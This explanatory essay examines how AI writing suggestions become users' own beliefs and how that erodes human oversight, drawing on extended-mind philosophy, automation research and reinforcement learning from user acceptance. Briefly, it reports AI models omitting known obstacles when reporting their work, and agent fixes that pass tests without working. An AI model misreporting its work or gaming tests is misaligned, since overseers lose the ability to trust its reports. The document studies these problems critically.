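# How AI Suggestions Become Users' Own Thoughts, and What This Does to Human Oversight

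## What it means to take an AI's suggestion as one's own thought

AI assistants now suggest words and judgements to people who are still working out what they think. A word processor may finish a writer's sentence, or a chatbot may propose an outline before the writer has one. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in human-computer interaction ask whether people come to treat these suggestions as their own ideas, and whether this makes them worse at noticing when a suggestion is wrong, slanted or against their interests. This matters well beyond writing because companies and regulators commonly count on a person to catch an AI system's errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that much of that job now falls to ordinary users. The companies that run chatbots tell users that the system can make mistakes and recommend that they check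 what it produces.

Suppose an analyst in a city transport department is writing a memo on whether to keep a night bus. Her word processor has inline completion, in which a language model (a program that predicts text) uses what she has typed so far to show a likely continuation in grey ahead of the cursor. She can press Tab to add the grey words to her draft, or keep typing to make them disappear.

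She types "The case for keeping the route depends on" and pauses. She is thinking about who rides it, mostly hospital cleaners coming off shift at two in the morning, but she hasn't put the thought into words yet. Grey text appears, completing the sentence with "how its cost per passenger compares with daytime routes." The suggestion is sensible, and she presses Tab to accept it.

The phrase shapes the rest of her work that afternoon. She looks up the cost per passenger, which is three times the daytime figure, as it would be for almost any bus running half empty at that hour. She adds a table, answers an objection about fixed costs, and recommends cutting the route. She gives the cleaners half a sentence near the end. Two weeks later a councillor asks her why the memo treats the decision as a question of cost. She answers fluently and with some feeling that public money is limited and a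 route has to compete with other uses of it. As far as she can tell, this is what she thinks and what she thought when she sat down to write, so she isn't lying or covering for the software.

The AI supplied nine of the document's perhaps twelve hundred words. The figures are right and the reasoning is competent. If something went wrong, it happened in the second the writer took to accept the AI's words by pressing a key.

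### Five claims that people run together

The worry about cases like this one is really a chain of five claims.

1. The suggestion arrives before the person's own idea is complete. The analyst had half a thought about the riders when the grey text appeared.
2. The person forgets where the idea came from, or never registers it. Pressing Tab takes no effort, and once she has pressed it the nine words look like all the others.
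3. People give less scrutiny to what feels like their own. Had a consultant proposed judging a night bus by daytime costs, the analyst might well have asked why.
4. Bad output therefore gets through, in this case into a recommendation to the council.
5. The ability to check weakens with use. After some years of finishing sentences that software has half written, she has had little practice at framing a question from nothing, and so has less to hold a suggestion up against.

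Each link in this sequence can hold or fail separately. If the analyst had outlined the memo on paper before opening the word processor, the suggestion would have come after she had formed her own idea, and she would probably have noticed that it departed from her outline. If she forgets where the phrase came from but rereads her drafts looking for faults, the forgetting does no harm. Careless checking also does no harm when the suggestions are good, so the amount of bad output that gets through depends as much on the software as on her.

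Bad output can also get through when users remember that it came from an AI. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves), who face so many requests for permission that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Those users still know that the requests come from a machine. Skills can also fade in someone who never mistakes the machine's work for her own, much as a driver can lose her sense of direction while knowing that she is following someone else's directions.

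An experiment in which users miss errors doesn't yet show that they took the errors for their own ideas, and one in which they forget their sources doesn't yet show that they missed anything. Evidence about timing has a similar limit. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, a pattern that Mitchell and colleagues list under anchoring bias. This supports the idea that order matters, but it doesn't show that people forget the source, since a person can lean towards the first answer she saw and still remember where she saw it.

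### The terms

Integrated assistance is AI help that appears inside a task while the person is still thinking. Inline completion is the clearest example. It differs from looking up an answer separately, as when an analyst opens another window, asks how other cities evaluate night buses, reads the reply and goes back to her draft. The line between the two is not sharp. Someone who talks a memo through with a chatbot from the start is closer to the inline case, even though the chatbot is in a separate window, because the help reaches her before she has formed a position.

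Absorption is taking up an AI's suggestion so that one remembers it, feels it or defends it as one's own thought. Any one of the three is enough. An analyst might recall, if asked, that the software supplied the words, and still feel that the idea was hers before the software produced it. Or she might feel lukewarm about the idea and defend it anyway because her name is on the memo. A memory test would detect only part of this, because it measures source memory, which is memory of where an idea came from rather than of the idea itself. A person can score well on such a test while arguing for the AI's phrase with full conviction.

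*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) focuses on belief offloading, in which an external system forms, maintains or revises a person's beliefs. Cognitive offloading is much broader and mostly harmless. The paper uses that term for engaging with the physical environment to reduce mental strain. People can offload onto the body, as when a reader tilts her head to read a sideways page, or into the world, as when she saves her passwords on a computer instead of memorizing them. Guingrich and colleagues add that habitual reliance on a tool may weaken the underlying ability until the person cannot manage without it. This can happen even when people don't mistake the tool's work for their own thinking, as when someone lets her browser fill in a password and knows that she didn't remember it herself.

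Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a writer might accept a spell-checker's "correction" that turns a colleague's unusual surname into a common noun, or leave "form" where she meant "from" because no red line appeared under it. In its textbook form, automation bias involves deferring to a machine because it is a machine. In absorption, the person doesn't think of the machine at all, so they aren't deferring to it. Both can lead to the same error, but they may well call for different remedies. A label saying "the AI wrote this" is meant for people who have lost track of the source, and it may not help someone who knows the source and trusts it too much.

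Mitchell and colleagues define oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The European Union's AI Act requires it for risky systems and, on their reading, expects overseers to stay alert to automation bias as well as to be able to disregard or reverse an output. For the memo, oversight has a narrower meaning, which is the analyst's own ability to notice bad AI output and to correct, reject or stop it. If she had looked at the nine grey words, thought "no, it's about the riders", and kept typing, that would have been oversight. Inline completion gave her about the simplest override possible, which was to ignore the suggestion, but an override doesn't help someone who sees no reason to use it.

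Calibration is how well a person's confidence matches how often she is right. Suppose the analyst accepts fifty factual suggestions and feels 80 per cent sure of each. If forty are correct, she is well calibrated; if only thirty are, she is overconfident. Someone who is right six times in ten, and is 60 per cent confident, is well calibrated even though she is often wrong. Calibration matters for oversight because people decide what to check by how confident they are. But it can only be measured on questions that have right answers, and how the memo should frame a decision about a night bus is not one of them.

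### Absorption compared with trust, persuasion and pasting

People rely on other minds all the time, and most of this reliance is unavoidable and no cause for regret. Absorption, which means taking an AI's suggestion as one's own thought, is easy to confuse with several respectable, or at least familiar, forms of this reliance.

If a transport economist had told the analyst to judge the route by cost per passenger, she would hold that view on the economist's authority, and she would know it. Guingrich and colleagues distinguish belief offloading from ordinary human testimony on the ground that an AI system generates or frames a belief the person would not have produced independently, rather than just passing on one held elsewhere. This seems overdrawn as a way of telling machines from human advisers, since a good consultant also frames questions in ways her client would never have thought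 of. Their distinction between explicit and implicit dependence is more useful. Dependence is explicit when a person thinks "I believe this because the model recommended it", and implicit when the model's framing shapes which considerations seem decisive to her. Because dependence is a fact about what caused the belief, she can depend on the system and still feel fully autonomous. Knowingly trusting an expert is therefore explicit dependence, while absorbing a suggestion as one's own thought is implicit.

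Persuasion happens in a different order. If a chatbot had argued for the cost comparison, and the analyst had weighed that argument against her thought about the cleaners and changed her mind, she would have given up one view for another and known why. With the memo, she accepted the phrase first and then looked for reasons. Those reasons may be good, since people often reach sound views this way, but she never used them to decide whether to accept the phrase.

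Her colleague down the corridor asks a chatbot for an entire memo and pastes it in under his own name. He may well check less than she does. Adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny has been called cognitive surrender, and a person can do it while knowing where every word came from. Because the colleague knows this, he can still disown the text or go back to it with suspicion.

A month later, these people might learn that a fault had biased the software's suggestions towards budget language or, in the case of the analyst who trusted the economist, that the economist had a stake in the outcome. That analyst would know which paragraph to reopen. The one who changed her mind could go through the argument again. The colleague who pasted the suggestion could reread his memo, if he were conscientious enough. The analyst who absorbed the phrase would find the news rather worrying for other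 people but would not connect it with the night bus.

### Misaligned output, and why it is hard to spot

Nothing in the nine words was false, but AI output can be misaligned without containing a factual error. It is misaligned when it departs from what the user wants or needs, for example by being slanted, flattering or misleading. If the completion had given the route forty thousand passengers a night, the analyst would have caught the error, because the number contradicts things she knows and can look up. A slanted but accurate completion contradicts none of them, so she would notice the slant only if she had the alternative framing in mind. The suggestion displaced that alternative before she had finished thinking of it, which is why timing comes first in the chain.

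People also check AI answers with unreliable shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, but slanted text can have both. They also note that generative AI produces long, open-ended output, often with no single correct answer to compare it with. Flattery is worse in one respect, because users enjoy it. The paper cites research in which sycophantic models validated users more often than human judges of the same situations did, and users preferred and trusted those models more.

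The definition is difficult to apply because somebody has to say what the user wants or needs. A councillor bent on savings would find the cost framing neutral. An experimenter can get round this by building a known slant into the assistant, but in ordinary use nobody has a known slant to work from.

Omissions are perhaps the hardest case, since the user sees no statement to object to. In November 2026 OpenAI released two AI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety document for the release, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section titled "Blocker Deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of that document by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), relays its overall finding that the models did about as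 well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend) but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

Suppose the analyst had asked such a model for three years of passenger numbers, and the file for one year was missing. The model could report a trend from the other two years without mentioning the gap, and every sentence in its report might be true. To catch the problem, she would have to ask about a file she has no reason to think is missing. OpenAI's tests concerned models reporting on their own work, not inline completion, so they don't measure absorption, but they do show that current models produce this kind of output. OpenAI also reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, and this fix requires nothing of the user.

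Four views of the matter differ on how far to rely on such repairs. The first is that tools have always been part of thinking. It draws on the extended mind, the philosophical thesis that tools outside the head can be literal parts of a person's mind. The second is that close integration wears down oversight, the third is that people stay vigilant and the harm is overstated, and the fourth is that safety should not depend on the user noticing. The views also differ on whether anything is lost when the analyst cannot tell the software's phrase from her own, whether she checks less because of it, and whether her checking should be the safeguard that keeps a bad suggestion from reaching the council.

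## The view that tools have always been part of thinking

The analyst's nine borrowed words seem less strange to someone who believes that people have always done part of their thinking with things outside their heads. A person doing long multiplication keeps most of the sum on paper. A Scrabble player shuffles the tiles on her rack until she sees a word. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that actions like moving the tiles are part of a person's thinking, not just an aid to it.

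Clark and Chalmers start from the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling blocks into gaps. She can rotate a block in her imagination or by pressing a button. They cite the cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio, who found that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often press it just to find out whether the block will fit, as they would by rotating it mentally. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates the block as fast as the button does. If the implant's work counts as part of the player's thinking, it is hard to see why the button's doesn't. The button's location outside the skull doesn't settle the question, because the dispute is about whether location matters. They conclude that if a part of the world does a job we would call thinking without hesitation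 if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs, using two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since people keep their beliefs while thinking about other things. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. They reject the objection that he believed only that the address was in the notebook, because this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what he does, as if one were to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs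 about her own memory.

They also describe a Twin Otto, who matters more for AI than the original. He is identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but he once wrote down the museum's address as 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and on this account he believes that the museum is there, so the error in his notebook is an error in his mind. The thesis therefore doesn't require a tool to be good for someone before it counts as part of her mind. Inga's memory can also be wrong, and it is still part of her mind.

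### Which of Otto's conditions an AI assistant meets

Clark and Chalmers think that only some of the things a person consults become part of her mind. They pick out four features of Otto's case: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily get the information, he automatically endorses what he finds, and he consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. They are least sure that past endorsement is necessary, because a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail on several of these counts, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, a description that now fits many more people.

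An AI assistant meets the first condition only in the sense that inline completion is available every time the analyst writes. In that sense it is more constant than Otto's notebook, which he leaves behind when he showers. But the notebook will give the same address tomorrow, whereas a language model may finish the same half-sentence differently, and its maker can replace the model overnight. The assistant is therefore a poor candidate for a store of beliefs, and a better one for an outside process like the Tetris button.

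The grey text meets the condition about easy access better than the notebook does. Otto has to think to look something up and then find the page, while the grey text appears without the analyst asking for it.

Automatic endorsement varies with the user and the occasion. The analyst accepted the cost phrase almost without pausing, but she may have ignored a dozen other suggestions that morning. We need experiments, rather than philosophy, to find out how often people accept an assistant's suggestions without scrutiny.

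The assistant clearly fails the condition about past endorsement. Otto put the address in his notebook because he had accepted it, but the analyst had never seen the cost phrase before it appeared. An assistant that searches her own old notes would come closer to meeting the condition. Clark and Chalmers raise the nearest case, a notebook that somebody else has tampered with, and ask whether Otto believes the inserted entries. They decline to give a definite answer.

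Once the analyst presses Tab and saves the file, however, the suggested phrase is in a document that she trusts and keeps at hand. If she rereads the memo before meeting the councillor, it serves her much as the notebook serves Otto. The software still fails the fourth condition, but the phrase now arguably meets it because of a single keystroke.

### Hybrid thinking as human nature

Clark applies the view to generative AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). He writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which fluidly take in non-biological resources. He thinks that recognizing this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI.

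The case that thinking with tools is part of human nature goes back to Clark and Chalmers. They compare people to fish, which swim so efficiently partly because they exploit eddies in the water, including some they make with their own tails. People use words in a similar way. A child grows up surrounded by language, and her brain develops in ways that depend on it. A philosopher who thinks best by writing puts down sentences and then responds to them. Clark and Chalmers also consider the "Naked Mind", the idea that only the resources a person carries everywhere really belong to her. They grant that these resources are of interest, but argue that they show only that a person's connection to her resources must be reliable, and that a connection to something outside the body can be reliable too.

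If this view is right, it would be fairer to compare the analyst with herself using a pad of paper, or using the same software but switching it on an hour later. An unaided thinker who frames every question from scratch is a poor standard, since hardly anybody has ever worked like that.

The history is less reassuring about AI in particular, because older tools such as paper and Scrabble tiles don't supply ready-made thoughts. Other people do, and Clark and Chalmers welcome the comparison. They suggest that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs could play the part of Otto's notebook for the other, and that a regular waiter might hold a diner's beliefs about her favourite meals. But people also learn to be wary of one another. Clark later restated the conditions for a tool to count as part of the mind, in a list that Adams and Aizawa reproduce in *Defending the Bounds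 of Cognition*. He wrote that information from such a tool "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny", and gave other people's opinions as an example of what does get scrutiny. An AI assistant offers something like another person's opinion, and is easier to consult than Otto's notebook.

### Being extended and being careful

The central difficulty for this view is that a tool becomes part of the mind partly because the user endorses its output automatically, which means without checking it. A user who checks each suggestion is treating the assistant as an outside source. When she stops checking, she comes closer to making the assistant part of her mind, but she also gives up conscious oversight of it.

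Clark (2015), in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, puts the problem as a dilemma about knowledge, in reply to the philosopher Pritchard, who holds that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it comes from the person's own cognitive ability. Pritchard retells Otto's story so that Otto notices his memory fading and deliberately adopts the notebook to compensate. Clark replies that the more Otto monitors the notebook, the less it works like memory, which people normally use without inspecting. It seems that one can have "knowing Otto or extended Otto, but not both".

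Clark responds that checking needn't be conscious. He borrows Pritchard's character Temp, who reads the temperature off a broken thermometer while a hidden helper adjusts the room to match it. If the helper took Wednesdays off, Temp might notice that his plans went wrong on those days and decide to ignore the thermometer then. Clark then imagines Temp2, who never consciously notices the pattern. Her brain comes to link signs of Wednesday with bad readings, and she ignores the thermometer on Wednesdays. If the helper moved his day off to Tuesday, she would slowly adjust.

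The mechanism comes from predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and weights each source of information by how reliable it has been in that setting. People rely less on their eyes in fog, for example, without deciding to. Clark argues that the brain weights a notebook in the same way as memory, so Otto can be careful about his notebook without stopping to examine it.

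This seems right about thermometers but is much less reassuring about the night bus. Temp2 learns because something goes wrong on Wednesdays. When the analyst accepts a slanted but accurate phrase, the memo reads well and she has an answer for the councillor, so nothing goes wrong that she could learn from. She has also seen hundreds of earlier completions turn out fine, and on Clark's account that should lead her brain to give the next one more weight. Unconscious monitoring might therefore protect people quite well from an assistant that often makes mistakes they later discover, but hardly at all from a dependable one with a slant. Clark calls the brain's use of expectations potentially dangerous. His example is the hollow side of a face mask, which seems to bulge outwards because a lifetime of seeing ordinary faces overrides the visual evidence.

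He does give conscious checking a role. If a calculator gives a number far from a person's rough estimate, she can ask whether the device is faulty or she typed the wrong figures. People can also teach one another how to test their beliefs and sources. But the calculator check works only if the person has already made a rough estimate, and the analyst was still making hers when the grey text appeared.

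Clark also borrows an example from the philosopher Vaesen of an airport scanner that occasionally projects a false image of a suspicious object, which keeps a bored operator alert. This is the closest he comes to a design for keeping people careful. He ends by asking how designers and users of new tools can be cautious while still aiming to absorb those tools deep into their thinking. He calls this a "delicate balancing act" and leaves it to future research.

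### Keeping smart tools in view

In *The reappearing tool*, Wheeler (2018) thinks the balance should tip towards caution for some AI. He writes about transparency, which he defines as a tool disappearing from its user's awareness during skilled use. A carpenter who is hammering well attends to the job rather than the hammer, and a blind person feels the pavement through her cane without noticing the cane. Designers of computer interfaces have often taken transparency as a sign of good work, and some philosophers think a tool must be transparent to become part of the mind. Wheeler quotes Carter, Clark and Palermos, who write that mind-extending tools should "by-pass the epistemic gatekeepers" of slow, conscious attention.

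Wheeler doesn't dispute this for hammers, but he argues that AI is different because a neural network may sort the world in ways its users don't. He cites work by Szegedy and colleagues on a network that had learned to tell pictures of cars from other pictures. When the researchers changed a few details too small for the eye to see, the network classed the cars as something else. If a system like that guides someone's decisions so smoothly that she no longer notices it, its odd classifications can influence her decisions for a long time before anything alerts her. If the extended mind thesis is true, those classifications are on the way to becoming her own, and she would presumably be morally responsible for them as she is for her other unconscious beliefs.

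The example involves a particular weakness of image classifiers from 2013, but the argument applies whenever a system and its user categorize some things differently. For instance, the software might treat a night bus as a budget item while the person using it is thinking about cleaners.

Wheeler's remedy is to design smart tools as "music not muzak". The Muzak company piped music into workplaces, in arrangements flattened so that workers would hear them without listening. People notice ordinary music even when nothing has gone wrong, and Wheeler wants them to notice smart technology in the same way. His models are road signs and the spoken directions of a map application, which people notice and can judge without stopping what they are doing. He doesn't want constant argument with machines, which he thinks most users would find intrusive.

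Inline completion already partly achieves this, since the analyst noticed the grey text, if only for about a second. But people can notice a suggestion without being able to judge it, just as a driver in a strange town can hear "turn left" without knowing whether that is the correct way.

Wheeler concludes that designers of this sort of technology should aim for tools that people rely on but that don't become part of their minds. This follows only if a tool must go unnoticed by its user to be part of the mind, which Smart, Andrada and Clowes deny in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*. If they are right, Clark's dilemma is weaker than it looks, because an assistant could be part of a writer's mind even if she sees every suggestion marked as the software's.

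Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Chiriatti and colleagues propose that AI acts even earlier, as a "System 0" that comes before conscious thought. The label partly fits the memo, since by the time the analyst was deliberating, she was deliberating about costs. But it fits inline completion imperfectly, because she already had half a thought about the riders and saw the suggested words before she accepted them. It better fits a system that selects which reports she reads, because that system shows her no suggestion she could reject.

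### Scaffolding that serves someone else

In one of the cases that Clark takes from Pritchard, Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar town and asks the first person she meets for directions. Pritchard allows that she then knows the way, provided that she would not believe something obviously false and that the town isn't known for dishonest informants. Such easy trust works where deception is unlikely, and it is especially unlikely in Otto's notebook because Otto is its only author and its only reader.

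Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, ask what happens when someone else builds the tool. They use "scaffolding" for any external structure that changes the mental demands of a task, such as a slide rule or a jacket left on a door handle as a reminder. Scaffolding is benign when it serves the interests of the person doing the task, and hostile when it undermines those interests and thereby serves someone else's. Their main example is the electronic gambling machine, along with the systems casinos use to manage it. They argue that such machines exploit people's ability to rely on outside structure. Similar exploitation occurs in nature, where females of one kind of firefly copy the mating signals of other species and eat the males that respond.

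The definition is strict. A calendar that wastes more time than it saves is bad scaffolding, but it isn't hostile, because nobody gains from it. The analyst's software isn't hostile either if it favours budget language because of an accident in its training. It would be hostile if a contractor hoping to run a cheaper replacement service had paid for the slant. Flattery is a harder case. Mitchell and colleagues noted that users like and trust it, and a company might profit when they come back, but one would still have to show that the flattery damages the user's interests in the task at hand.

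Timms and Spurrett also distinguish shallow scaffolding, which supplies a cue, from deep scaffolding, which does a large share of the work. A month planner is deep because it lets someone spot two free days at a glance instead of through a tedious search. Language models are surely deep in this sense, which makes hostility harder to see. People can at least read a misleading sign, but a system's answer may show no trace of a slant in how the system reached it.

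The philosopher Sterelny has argued that exploitation of this kind is unlikely to be a serious problem. He says that shared resources become reliable because many people share them, and that exploiting people in this way would rarely be worthwhile. Timms and Spurrett disagree, and gambling machines are hard to reconcile with his second point. AI assistants raise doubts about his first point. Thousands of people use the same street map, and some of them will report a missing road, but the analyst's suggestion appeared on one screen, in answer to one half-written sentence, and very likely nobody else saw it.

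### Whether it matters where the mind ends

Adams and Aizawa reject the claim that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. They open their reply to Clark with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse defenders of the extended mind of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that a thing is part of someone's thinking because it interacts closely with her. Nerves, for example, are coupled to the muscles they control but aren't part of them. Adams and Aizawa say that whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is, and they propose that it must involve content that doesn't get its meaning from convention. The word "dog" means dog because English speakers use it that way, whereas a brain state has its meaning without any such agreement.

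Clark answers that people sometimes think by picturing overlapping circles to represent sets, and that these circles get their meaning from convention. Adams and Aizawa reply that this confuses how a mental image came about with what gives it its meaning. Nobody could have pictured a car before there were cars, they argue, but it doesn't follow that the image gets its meaning from the people who make cars.

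They also hold that brains process information by different principles from those of electronic devices, and they cite language, face recognition and driving as things only the brain could do. Machines now do all three, so these examples no longer support the claim. The claim could still be true, because a machine could produce good English by principles quite unlike a brain's.

The charge of fallacy is weaker than the demand for an account of what makes something cognitive. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it plays the role that memory plays for Inga, not merely because he is coupled to it. The coupling is part of what lets it play that role. Adams and Maher (a different Adams), in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but they add the condition that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means.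 The analyst and her software would have trouble meeting that condition, because only the analyst had to answer when the councillor asked why the memo was about cost.

Most of the worry about oversight remains whether the software is part of the analyst's mind or an outside aid. Either way, it introduces a slant that she can't detect, the same memo reaches the council, and the same experiment would show how often such memos get through. Timms and Spurrett set aside the question of where the mind ends, and their argument is no weaker for it.

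Whether tools count as part of thinking affects what people owe one another. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may in some cases matter morally as much as interfering with their person. If so, a company that secretly biased its assistant would be doing something closer to altering a customer's memory than to showing her an advertisement. This view also gives some support to regulating a person and her AI as one system.

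This view also affects what counts as losing a skill. Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, contrasts the fear that people who hand over their thinking will lose their abilities with the hope that person and machine together form a more capable unit. His example is the employee of the AI company DeepMind who sat opposite the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and played the moves that the program AlphaGo selected. In a sense, this man won four games out of five, but he could not have done so without the program. Nyholm treats such a drop in ability as one of Clark and Chalmers' marks of a coupled system. Even if we call the pair a brilliant Go player, the match score doesn't show whether the man could have spotted a losing move before he placed the stone.

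## The view that close integration wears down oversight

The man who placed AlphaGo's stones only had to put them where the program chose. The operator of an automated chemical plant has a harder job, because she must notice when the system fails and take over. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the more such a system does, the less prepared its operator will be when it fails.

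Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began with the loss of skill. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new level of output with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long time watching a machine do this job, the experienced operator may be a beginner again, and she has to take over just when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Her knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

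Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". She added that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

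Bainbridge's brief remarks on computers that give advice are closer to the case of the analyst and her night bus. Someone who follows advice reacts more slowly than someone who works out the steps herself, and gets no practice in thinking. People also remember material better the more they have thought about its meaning. Bainbridge therefore wondered how much an operator would learn from a display so clear that he could take it in without thinking. Grey text that finishes a writer's sentence is close to being such a display.

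### Two jobs for one user

Bainbridge's operator was there to supervise, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an AI agent has to supervise it while trying to get her own work done. Suppose she has asked an agent to reorganize her department's files. She wants the job finished by five o'clock, but she must also decide whether a command to delete a folder is safe, and each check delays her.

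An agent also produces written reasoning, changing plans, and messages to and from other programs faster than she can follow. She may not be able to find out even why it changed its plan. Approving each step properly requires slow, deliberate thought, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that people do not easily switch to this from quick, intuitive judgement in the middle of a task. After approving thirty harmless requests, she will probably treat the next one the same way.

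For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. But they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and one of their shortcuts was to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. Tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents' fixes that pass the tests but still don't work.

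Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and interviews like these can't show whether the developers used to check more carefully. The study also left out tools that only complete code as the programmer types, so it is better evidence about supervising agents than about inline completion.

Finally, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on AI get less practice at looking for evidence, comparing points of view and doubting what they read, which are skills they need to review the AI's work. Beginners may never acquire these skills. Experts are at risk near the limits of their knowledge, for example when an experienced programmer has an agent write code in a language that is new to her. Mitchell and colleagues summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their proposed remedies include compulsory breaks and planted errors.

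### When approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the harm could spread beyond the user to later AI models, because companies commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. If the explanation reads well, a tired user approves a weak plan that an alert one would reject. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and plans that are easy to skim. These make the next user less likely to check, and her approvals go into the next round of training. This feedback loop could form without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and don't show it happening in a real product.

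The first half of the loop exists in a real product, the code editor Cursor. Programmers accept its inline suggestions by pressing Tab, as the analyst did. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on what users accept and reject. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns to do whatever earns a higher score. The system handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs about two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

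In their simplified example, the model scores 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when she rejects it, and scores 0 when it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average score for making a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Careful users might accept a slanted suggestion one time in ten, and hurried users four times in ten. With careful users, the suggestion scores −0.15 on average, and the model learns to hold it back. With hurried users, it is just as bad but scores +0.15, so the model learns to show it.

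Cursor's real scoring is more complicated, and the results may well be good for programmers. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. But the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the suggestions got better or the users got less careful. Programmers have some protection because bad code often fails when they run it, while the analyst has no similar test for her memo.

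Companies also have other ways to train these models. GitHub, which makes a rival coding assistant, says it refined its edit-suggestion model with an automated grader its engineers designed. Mitchell and colleagues mention the shift towards feedback from AI systems as one more reason not to count on human feedback to correct models. That seems right, but the shift also weakens the loop they describe, because if tired people no longer do the grading, their tiredness has less effect on what the next model learns.

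### How a borrowed belief settles in

A tired reviewer keeps her standards and could apply them after a night's sleep, but Guingrich and colleagues describe a process, belief offloading, that could change the standards themselves. In their account, a person hands over part of the work of believing to an AI system in three stages.

The first condition is uptake, which means the system's output has to be part of the reason the user comes to hold the belief, and not just remind her of something she already thought. The second is formation, in which she reasons from the belief or acts on it. The third is integration, in which the belief lasts and keeps guiding her in other situations. Guingrich and colleagues first present all three as necessary, then say that the first two may be enough and that the third marks the point where the belief becomes stable. The conditions are probably best read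 as a scale.

Their main example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation, and he starts shopping there. In time other people see him as the sort of person who shops at Waitrose, and so does he. Without the suggestion, he might have chosen ALDI, which is cheaper and which most of his friends use. In a second version, the chatbot tells him that Waitrose is closer but more expensive, and he decides on ALDI. Here he has handed over only the search and still makes the choice himself.

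The stakes in a grocery shop are low, but beliefs are connected. Guingrich and colleagues borrow a psychological model in which a person's beliefs, her evidence and her sense of what others expect form a network. When one belief changes, the beliefs tied to it change too, especially the closely tied ones, so a change to a belief with many ties can affect much of the network. The analyst can conclude that this bus costs too much without changing many other beliefs, but if she comes to think that a public service should be justified by its cost per user, she may also change her mind about libraries and parks. One belief taken from an AI can also lead a person to many others later. For example, if a chatbot convinces her that certain news sources are reliable, she may then believe what they report.

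The analyst can meet the first condition while feeling entirely autonomous, because people can't identify what caused a belief just by introspecting. She remembers the work she did after pressing Tab, which was her own. But she can't tell how much she depended on the software, because she doesn't know what memo she would have written without it. The newcomer in Cambridge is in a better position, since he at least asked for a recommendation. Guingrich and colleagues call cases like the analyst's unintentional, meaning that a default, a ranking or the framing of a question steers someone who never asked for a judgement.

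This is a problem for oversight because she may use the borrowed belief to check the next suggestion. A month later, the software might complete a sentence about library opening hours with a phrase about cost per visitor. Even if she read it slowly and was fully rested, she could still find it sensible because it agrees with what she now thinks. Better working hours, which would help a tired reviewer, would not solve this problem.

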